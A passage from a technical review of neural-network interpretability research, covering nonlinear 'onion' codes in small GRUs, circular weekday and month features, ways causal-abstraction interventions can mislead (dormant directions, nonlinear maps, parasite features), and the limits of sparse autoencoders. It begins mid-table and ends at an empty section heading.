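|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Directions for each pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
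| Token vectors scaled by position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Each number is the share of interventions that produced exactly the intended sequence, averaged over five training runs. Csordás and colleagues call the magnitude-based code an onion representation, because a reader has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

### Reading the second digit of 3.7

A single number can store the digits 3 and 7 in order if we multiply the first by 1 and the second by 0.1, then add the results to get 3.7. Rounding down recovers the 3. Subtracting it leaves 0.7, and multiplying by ten gives the 7. A linear probe computes $ax + b$, so it can't read the second digit directly from the stored number. It would have to return 7 for both 3.7 and 4.7, which is possible only if $a = 0$, and then it returns 7 for every number.

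Changing the second digit is easier than reading it. To replace the 7 in 3.7 with 2, add $0.1 \times (2 - 7) = -0.5$, which gives 3.2. The intervention on the GRUs works the same way, with token vectors in place of digits.

In this code, the digits are still the fillers, and the numbers 1 and 0.1 are the roles for the two places. But both roles lie on one line, so the linear unbinding that works for tensor products fails. To extract the second digit, we would need a number $u$ with $0.1u = 1$ and $1u = 0$. The first equation gives $u = 10$, which doesn't satisfy the second. Multiplying 3.7 by 10 gives 37, which is the 7 we wanted plus 30 from the first digit.

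Csordás and colleagues also built a toy network in which each token has 0.4 times the scale of the one before, so "a b a" becomes $a + 0.4b + 0.16a$. Because the factor is below 0.5, all the later tokens together weigh less than the current one, since $0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + \dots$ never exceeds 0.67. The network can therefore output the strongest token, subtract it, and move to the next. It repeated every test sequence correctly.

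Whether such a code counts as nonlinear depends on whether the term refers to how features are stored or how they are read back. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calls features linearly accessible if a linear map can read them back, and distinguishes this from linear representation. The toy's features are linearly represented, because its state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token in each position, but they are not linearly accessible.

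### How strong is the counterexample?

As the last row of the table shows, the magnitude-based intervention also works in the largest networks, which have separate directions for each position, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it works there because the large networks' gates also close in order and the intervention learns a separate scale for every unit. The case that the small networks store information by magnitude therefore also depends on the failure of the two linear searches.

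To check whether those searches failed only because small networks are hard to search, the researchers trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating. Peeling depends on that feedback, so these networks could not peel. In the 64-unit versions, swapping pairs worked 95% of the time and the magnitude-based intervention only 41%, so the search can find a linear code in a network of this size when there is one. These small networks also repeated almost every sequence correctly, which shows that having few units doesn't force a network to use magnitudes.

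In the original 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the full sequence 1% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer 4%. A probe designed to extract one token at a time recovered it 97% of the time. Someone using only the first two probes would have concluded that the state held almost no information about the sequence.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models may also be under pressure to compress, but they tested no transformers and are cautious about how far their finding extends. An onion code suits a network that uses its items in a fixed order, but it works poorly when a network must look items up in any order, as a language model must. A transformer also has less need for an onion code because it keeps a separate vector for every token.

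### Days of the week on a circle

Large language models contain features that don't fit on a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude could be split into independent parts, but a circle can't be, because fixing its horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical ones.

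To find such features, they grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by similarity and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The language model Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the state to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole state. The plane therefore holds nearly all the information about the starting day that the later layers use.

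The circle is still easy to read. If the seven days sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, the dot product of each day's position with Monday's is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear because they lie in a flat subspace of few dimensions, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. The circle refutes the idea that every feature is a single direction, but a linear map can still read it, unlike the code in the small GRUs.

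Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning six steps around the circle. When they copied the relevant part of the state from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model wrote the predicted total in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never wrote a month. For questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state still gave the correct total 63% of the time, so the mistake was often in converting the total to a month.

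The addition also involves circles, but these represent numbers. Linear probes could read the total's position on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, where the position on the period-10 circle gives the last digit. Changing these positions changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. However, the researchers had to make the changes ten times larger, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else. The month seems to enter and leave the calculation as a position on the calendar circle. Intervening on that circle can change the starting month without showing how the model adds.

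### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

If a feature lies on a curve, moving the model's state in a straight line may produce a state the model never otherwise reaches. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, the midpoint between two opposite points is the centre, which is equally far from every day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth curves through Llama 3.1 8B's average states for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Moving the state along the weekday curve shifted probability from each day to the next, while moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that were not neighbours. Across the four tasks, the straight path took the model's outputs on average 2.8 times as far from its ordinary outputs as the curved path did.

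The curve through the seven known points is a guess, though. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the model uses the space between them. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed the state at layer 28 of 32, where it is already close to the output. Changing it at layer 2 instead had little effect near each day and caused a rapid switch between days.

Time of day did little to fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moved the state toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart and clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while equally large pushes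 off the circle, along the difference between late and early, changed it by one to two hours. When it was unclear which day was meant, the state moved toward the centre instead of around the edge. In almost 33,000 excerpts of web text, the context mostly shifted all seven days together and left the gaps empty.

So the weekday circle is better described as seven points in a ring than as a continuous scale. Continuous features such as colour or age may behave differently, since weekdays are already separate from one another. Gupta and colleagues leave those features for later work.

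### Is there a nonlinear variable in any large language model?

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable (a variable of a proposed algorithm) nonlinearly. A revised version that cites work from May 2026 keeps the statement.

The later evidence does not overturn it. Feucht and colleagues found the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer in flat eight-dimensional subspaces. The weekday circle lies in a plane, and there appear to be no values between the days that would need a curve to describe them. The September 2026 survey lists spirals for numbers and for the periodic table, and an unusual code in GPT-2 Large related to the word "an". But finding a nonlinear pattern does not by itself show that the model stores a causal variable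 nonlinearly, and a spiral, like a circle, can lie in a flat subspace.

The strong hypothesis is therefore false if it means one direction per feature, and the small GRUs show that it is false for neural networks in general. For large language models, a looser version has not been ruled out, in which each causal variable occupies a flat subspace of a few dimensions. The evidence for this version is harder to judge, because the studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax that Geiger, Harding and Icard list all looked for variables with linear methods, which would have missed the sequence in the 64-unit GRUs. Allowing any nonlinear map would not solve the problem, because under mild conditions some such map matches a network to almost any algorithm.

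## When does a successful intervention give a wrong explanation?

If researchers swap part of a hidden state and the network gives the predicted answer, something in that part affects the output. They often draw the stronger conclusion that the network carries out a particular algorithm. The theory behind this conclusion is causal abstraction, but since 2023 researchers have found several ways for a network to pass its test without carrying out that algorithm.

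### Matching an algorithm to a network

An algorithm and a network are both sets of variables, each computed from earlier ones. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and lets everything after it run as usual. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables and changing the counterpart in the network always have matching effects. More exactly, there must be a map $\tau$ from network states to the algorithm's variables such that

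$$\tau(\text{network after an intervention}) = \text{algorithm after the matching intervention}$$

Geiger, Harding and Icard wired a small network by hand that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. Two of its hidden units compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the left pair. With inputs of 0 or 1, both units are 0 if the left pair is equal, and one of them is 1 if it isn't. Together they correspond to the algorithm's variable "left pair equal". Setting that variable to false in the algorithm should therefore change the answer in the same way as setting one of the two units to 1 in the network.

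Trained networks seldom store a variable in its own units, so the theory lets researchers first transform the hidden state, for instance by rotating it, using a function called the alignment map. Distributed alignment search trains this map to raise the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. A high score may therefore result as much from the map as from the network.

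### A patch that takes a different route

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how a swap can succeed without changing the information the network normally uses. Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units.

| Unit | Value for input $x$ | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | $x$ | 1 |

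Only unit 3 affects the output on real inputs. Suppose a researcher thinks the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ stores the number, and tests this by patching along it from the input 5 into the input 1. The two states are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. The patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the second state, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly what the researcher's hypothesis predicts, yet unit 3 still holds 1. The patch took the number from unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and changed the output through unit 2, which is always 0 on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of unit 1 disconnected and that of unit 2 dormant.

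This can easily happen in the feedforward layers of transformers, which have more hidden units than outputs, so the next matrix ignores many directions. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in GPT-2, using sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to", which should continue with "Mary". Alignment search found a direction in a feedforward layer that seemed to encode the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions in most feedforward layers between two parts of a model when one part passes a feature to the other. The same mechanism might explain why researchers can change a fact in a model by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

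Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by keeping only the part of it that the next matrix can read and checking whether the patch still worked. Wu and colleagues point out that even unit 3, the genuine direction, fails this test in the toy network, because patching along its readable part gives 1.8 instead of 5. The suspicious direction does slightly better, giving 2.6. If the readable part is first stretched to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, both directions give 5. Either way, the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the suspicious one in this network.

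They also observe that the network can be seen as computing $x - x + x$. If we split its state along unit 3, $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$, the three parts contribute $x$, $x$ and $-x$ to the output. On this view, the suspicious direction does carry the number, but another part of the state normally cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, but find it implausible that so many layers of a real model would contain pairs that cancel exactly.

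GPT-2 provides weaker evidence than the toy example. Wu and colleagues note that patches in the feedforward layers reached an interchange intervention accuracy of only 0.0% to 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far each patch closed the gap between the scores of the two names. The patches changed the scores but hardly ever produced the intended name, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The toy network still gives reason for caution because its score is perfect.

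### A map that does the computing

A map less restricted than a rotation can carry out part of the algorithm itself, as another circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrates. The circuit has two inner variables, $D_1$ for whether the left pair is equal and $D_2$ for the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs. The output copies $D_2$. Nothing in the circuit represents whether the right pair is equal, but this can be worked out from $D_1$ and $D_2$, because the right pair is equal exactly when they agree.

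Suppose a map calculates "right pair equal" in this way, and both pairs start out equal, so that $D_1 = D_2 = 1$. To make the left pair unequal without changing the right pair, the map has to set both $D_1$ and $D_2$ to 0. The output changes as the two-step algorithm predicts, but it changes because the map rewrote the final answer, so the map compared the two pairs and the circuit did not.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a map of some kind can match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five assumptions:

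- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives each input a different hidden state.
- Every layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. If each state corresponds to only one input, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the state. It can then compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and select a state that leads to that answer. Such a map amounts to an enormous lookup table. The theorem shows that one exists, but not whether anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

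In practice, such a map was easy to learn. The experiments used the task with the two names and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps, which were invertible neural networks, reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. The maps also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to learn the task.

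A finding about where information is stored also disappeared when the maps were more flexible. In small networks trained on the two-pairs task, linear maps found the equality variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so a researcher who used only those would have no reason to think that the layers differed.

### When gender controls the verb

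Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a successful intervention can still give a wrong explanation when only linear maps are allowed. Their main example is a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

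Suppose a hidden state contains a number $g$ for gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and a number $n$ that controls the verb, which is plural if $n$ is above 0. The later layers don't use $g$ to compute the verb. If one sentence has a man as its subject and another has a woman, both subjects are singular, so the states $(g, n)$ are $(-1, -1)$ for the man and $(1, -1)$ for the woman, and the model continues both sentences with "is".

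Patching along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the woman's state into the man's adds $(1, 1)$, which moves the state to $(0, 0)$, on the border between "is" and "are". No rotation can move it past this border, because a rotation adds at most half of the gender difference to $n$. A general linear map can add the difference multiplied by any factor $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the full difference of 2 is added to $n$, the state becomes $(1, 1)$, and the model outputs "are". The intervention makes gender look like the cause of the verb form, although the model does not use gender to choose it.

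Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. If the two are at right angles, a suitable $\lambda$ must also satisfy

$$\frac{\text{farthest that } n \text{ may have to move}}{\text{smallest gap between the genders}} < \lambda < \frac{\text{smallest distance from } n \text{ to the border}}{\text{largest spread within a gender}}$$

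The left side makes the multiplied difference large enough to change the verb. The right side keeps small differences between masculine subjects from changing it. Both conditions hold whenever each group is tight and the two groups are far apart, which is common for features that a model represents clearly. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for pure rotations, but their result requires a much larger gap between the groups because a rotation can't amplify differences.

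They then found parasite features in real models. Their map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies another linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this was enough for the subject's gender to control the verb's number in many layers. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did equally well, and in its best layer it made the intended verb form about 12 times more likely relative to the other. Unlike the dormant direction in the toy network, this steering direction is one the model uses for ordinary number agreement.

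Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls number, so this example does no harm. The second case is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the ones column to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this carry, then setting that variable to its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked very well at layer 20.

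Three further checks suggest that the two coordinates found by the original map could change the model's answer but were not what the model normally used to carry. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, which makes no arithmetical sense, and every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. When they removed the two coordinates, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. When they moved hidden states across the plane of those coordinates, the answer changed along one diagonal, but states with and without a carry were separated along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

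The removal result isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes make up for a missing part. Llama may also still have a carry variable, stored nonlinearly or somewhere else, but the checks undermine the claim that this intervention had found it.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even without parasites, more than one explanation may fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that different subsets of a network's parts could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single subset could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the test of causal abstraction for the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of that network.

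Some differences between explanations are harmless. For example, one algorithm might compare both pairs separately, while another compares only the left pair and then does the rest in a single step. Both can be true of the same network, because the second just leaves out a detail. Differences are more serious when the explanations lead to different predictions about what the network would do in a new situation, or different conclusions about which part to change to correct a mistake.

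The best-scoring explanation isn't always the best one either. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the two-pairs algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as equal. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. The ordinary algorithm fits slightly less well, but it is simpler, and it lets us say that the network's answer is wrong because it misrepresents this pair.

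### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Restricting the map helps. As Pythia-410m learned the task with the names, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the strongest nonlinear map was near perfect from the start. But the parasites show that linear maps are still too permissive, and stricter maps can miss information that is there, as the linear searches did in the small GRUs that store position as size. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no general rule for choosing between these risks. A researcher who allows only linear maps also can't use the result as evidence that the information is linear.

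Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorised their training examples. The nonlinear maps for the name task worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly on sentences with unfamiliar ones. Parasites, however, pass this kind of test. Sutter and colleagues also used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives that were all new to the map, swapping the topic made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map had learned where the model represents topics and how to steer its verdict, both of which carried over to new words, but it had linked topic to sentiment, which the model keeps separate.

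An untrained network is a useful baseline for a similar reason. If a map reaches 100% on random weights, then 100% on a trained model is no evidence about what training produced. A low score on random weights is less informative, because a spurious map can exploit features that appear only through training. A better test is to search the trained model for a nonsensical algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues did when they made the carry add 7. Hewitt and Liang tested probes in a similar way, using random word tags. If the search finds the nonsensical algorithm as easily as the hypothesized one, its success is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

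Mathematical guarantees can remove some of the ambiguity. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider hidden states divided into blocks of coordinates, with one concept per block. They ask how a state can be redescribed without changing what interventions on its blocks mean. Interventions keep their meaning under any reversible change within a block. They also keep it when coordinates move to new positions, as long as one tracks which coordinates belong together. Any redescription that mixes blocks will break at least one possible explanation.

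Their example has two variables that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the new first coordinate is 1 if the old variables differ and 0 if they agree, while the second stays the same. Setting the old first variable to 0 now means copying the second coordinate into the first, rather than fixing one coordinate at a chosen value. The map that created a "right pair" variable mixed $D_1$ and $D_2$ similarly. The theorem is useful if a training method can guarantee that it recovers the right blocks. It doesn't establish whether an ordinary language model has such blocks, and Zaghw and colleagues tried their approach only on small artificial data.

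Researchers can also check the measures on systems whose workings are known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) did this with ten systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a computer chip from the 1970s, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote a correct explanation and some deliberately incorrect ones, then compared more than thirty measures. In six tests with subtle errors, interchange intervention accuracy detected the errors in only two. One reason is that it checks the final output, so it can miss mistakes in the intermediate steps.

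Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It intervenes on several variables at once and compares the intermediate results as well as the output. It also disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out, since leaving a part out implies that it has no effect. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare errors take longer to find. In the compiled transformer, one wrong explanation failed only when the first item in a list was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect this grew in proportion to the length of the list. Méloux and colleagues also warn that the measure tests an explanation together with its map, so an explanation can still pass if its map is made complicated enough.

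If the right algorithm is hard to identify, it may be easier to test whether two models use the same one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) alter parts of each model that don't affect the task, which gives many variants that should all share its algorithm. If the two models use the same algorithm, each model's hidden states should be about as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants.

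Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. On the task with the names, agreement between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, far below the 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families solve the task differently. The method doesn't show what the shared algorithm is, and it depends on earlier interventions to decide which parts of a model are irrelevant.

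### What careful interventions can establish

A successful intervention always shows something about how to control the model. Swapping gender in Pythia-1b does change the verb, and someone who only wants to steer the model may not care why. If the intervention uses no learned map, it also shows something about where the relevant information is located, as when a researcher swaps the whole hidden state at "author" and the verb changes.

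To claim that a model normally uses a particular variable, a researcher needs evidence beyond the results that the search was optimised to produce. Lakretz and colleagues had such evidence for the number units they found in an LSTM. It came from the units' ordinary activity, the effects of removing them and the network's own connections, and none of it depended on training a map.

A learned direction can have similar support. In the names task, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that they consider genuine. They looked where earlier analysis of GPT-2 had indicated the model should keep the order of the names. They then tested how the model uses the direction, in addition to checking that a patch changed the final answer. They think that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem than patches inside feedforward layers. Alignment search had proposed both this direction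 and the misleading one, and telling them apart required knowledge of the surrounding mechanism.

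## Can vectors be translated into units that people can read?

Probes and alignment search require researchers to guess in advance what a hidden state holds, such as grammatical number or the carried 1 in an addition problem. Two other methods don't require a guess. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and people then try to name the directions. A natural language autoencoder describes the state in English. Both are trained mainly to rebuild the original vector, and most arguments about them are over what a good reconstruction proves.

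### Splitting a hidden state into a few directions

An SAE consists of an encoder and a dictionary. For a hidden state $x$, the encoder computes one number for each entry $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

An entry is active if its number is above zero. The dictionary gives each entry a direction $d_i$, and the SAE rebuilds the state by adding up the directions of the active entries:

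$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Researchers usually call the entries features, although an entry need not match any property that the model itself represents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of a loss with two terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number and strength of the active entries. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the entries small and the directions long.

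The three directions 120 degrees apart, $a$, $b$ and $c$, show why the penalty is necessary. The state $(1, 0)$ equals $a$, but because the three directions add up to zero, it also equals $2a + b + c$ and $3a + 2b + 2c$. All three sums reconstruct the state exactly, but their penalties are $\lambda$, $4\lambda$ and $7\lambda$, so training favours the first. The penalty also causes a small error. If $a$ is the only active entry, with strength $z$, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE gives 0.9 where the true value is 1. Several later designs limit the active entries directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest numbers for each state and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of states, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

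### Entries found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large commercial model by training three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, on states from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the states. In the largest SAE, 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

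Training does not name the entries, so a person or a language model has to read the passages in which an entry is most active and work out what they have in common. For one entry, those passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well passages fitted an entry's name. The bridge entry was also active for images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Other entries responded to the same concept in several languages, or to both insecure code and discussions of insecure code. Changing an entry's strength changed the model's output in ways that fitted the entry's name.

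The steering results are better evidence than the names, because a name can fit an entry's top passages for the wrong reason. Automatic scoring usually tests whether the name predicts when the entry will be active in other text. But Šekrst and Geld (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026) note that a name can score well by capturing something only correlated with what the direction does, and then fail on different data. "Song titles" would have been such a name for unit 221 in BERT. Templeton and colleagues chose their first examples because they were easy to interpret. They also say that their set of entries is incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations.

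### Tracing how entries combine

A list of active entries doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Attribution graphs are meant to show this. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the outputs of the model's feedforward layers using a few active entries. They then run a prompt and fix the attention weights at the values the model computed for it. With those weights fixed, one entry's direct influence on a later one is its activity multiplied by a constant. The graph shows the largest of these influences, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

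In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an experiment described by Šekrst and Geld. In the graph, an entry for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The graph provided only a hypothesis about the model, since its entries belonged to the transcoder. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas entry and substituted others. When they substituted one for California, the model itself answered "Sacramento". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the model had to combine two facts, and the intervention shows that its answer depended on the intermediate step of identifying the state.

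Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also takes a lot of human work. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. This is a particular limitation for questions about composition. In the bracket-matching transformers that Sharma and colleagues studied, the correct answer depended on which word a head attended to.

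### High scores without the right features

An SAE is hard to check on a real model because nobody has a list of the model's true features. So Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from a known list of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each vector by adding up about 20 of them. They also gave every SAE the correct number of entries and the correct target for how many should be active.

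When all the directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variation, but its entries closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues then made the data more like language, with some directions in about 6% of the vectors and others in about one in 300,000. The SAEs explained 71% of the variation in this data. TopK found 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a design called Matryoshka found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of directions make up about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variation while missing almost all the rare directions.

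Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed random. One version had fixed random dictionary directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the dictionary directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Test | Trained SAE | Version with random parts |
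|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well names predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single entries match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are stronger evidence against the tests than against the entries. If a random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, a high score is weak evidence that training found anything. It is less surprising that random parts can produce entries with good names, because with a random dictionary, the encoder can still learn when each entry should be active. With a random encoder, each entry responds to a random direction, and the annotators who studied BERT found patterns for random directions about as often as for units.

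The third version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever direction training moves it toward, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. This version can therefore learn a good deal, so a high score for it is weaker evidence against SAEs than a high score for either of the other two.

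### When one entry stands for a combination

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find the one correct list of features. Such a list must be unique and complete, and its features must not split into simpler ones. To test completeness, they took features from a larger SAE for GPT-2 and added them one at a time to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

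To test whether an SAE's entries could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on its dictionary directions. The second SAE split an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled entries in smaller SAEs, so some entries in large SAEs are combinations of simpler ones.

The sparsity penalty can push an SAE to learn such composite entries. Suppose a model stores "blue" and "square" as directions of length 1 at right angles. An SAE with a separate entry for each needs both at strength 1 to rebuild a blue square, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry for blue squares can rebuild it at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six simple entries, while in a larger one the penalty favours learning all nine combinations.

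Composite entries are a serious problem for studying composition. Nine entries such as "blue square" and "red triangle" make it look as if the model has nine separate concepts, even if it combines colours and shapes freely. An entry for "not good" would not show whether the model combines the two words or has stored the phrase whole. The dictionary that Zhang and McCoy derived from fillers and roles had entries like "actor as subject", and someone who saw only those entries would not know that they shared parts. Interventions are also less reliable, because switching off an entry for "blue" may have no effect on blue squares.

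Feature absorption has a similar cause. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of an entry that is at first active for all numerical quantities but stops responding to dates once a separate entry for dates appears. If the direction of the date entry includes what dates share with other numbers, the date entry can rebuild the state on its own, and leaving the number entry off reduces the penalty. The number entry's top passages would still all contain numbers, so a reader could not tell from them that the entry misses dates.

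Matryoshka SAEs are a partial remedy. They have to rebuild the state from a small first group of entries alone, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on. General entries therefore can't rely on more specific ones to fill their gaps. In benchmark tests, this substantially reduced both absorption and composite entries without eliminating them. But Matryoshka SAEs missed more than 90% of the directions in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues.

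Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task instead of looking for the one right dictionary. But Martin-Linares and Ling note that when labelled examples exist, a simple probe on the hidden states often does as well as an SAE or better. The clearest advantage of SAEs is that they can find properties nobody thought to label.

### Does another training run find the same entries?

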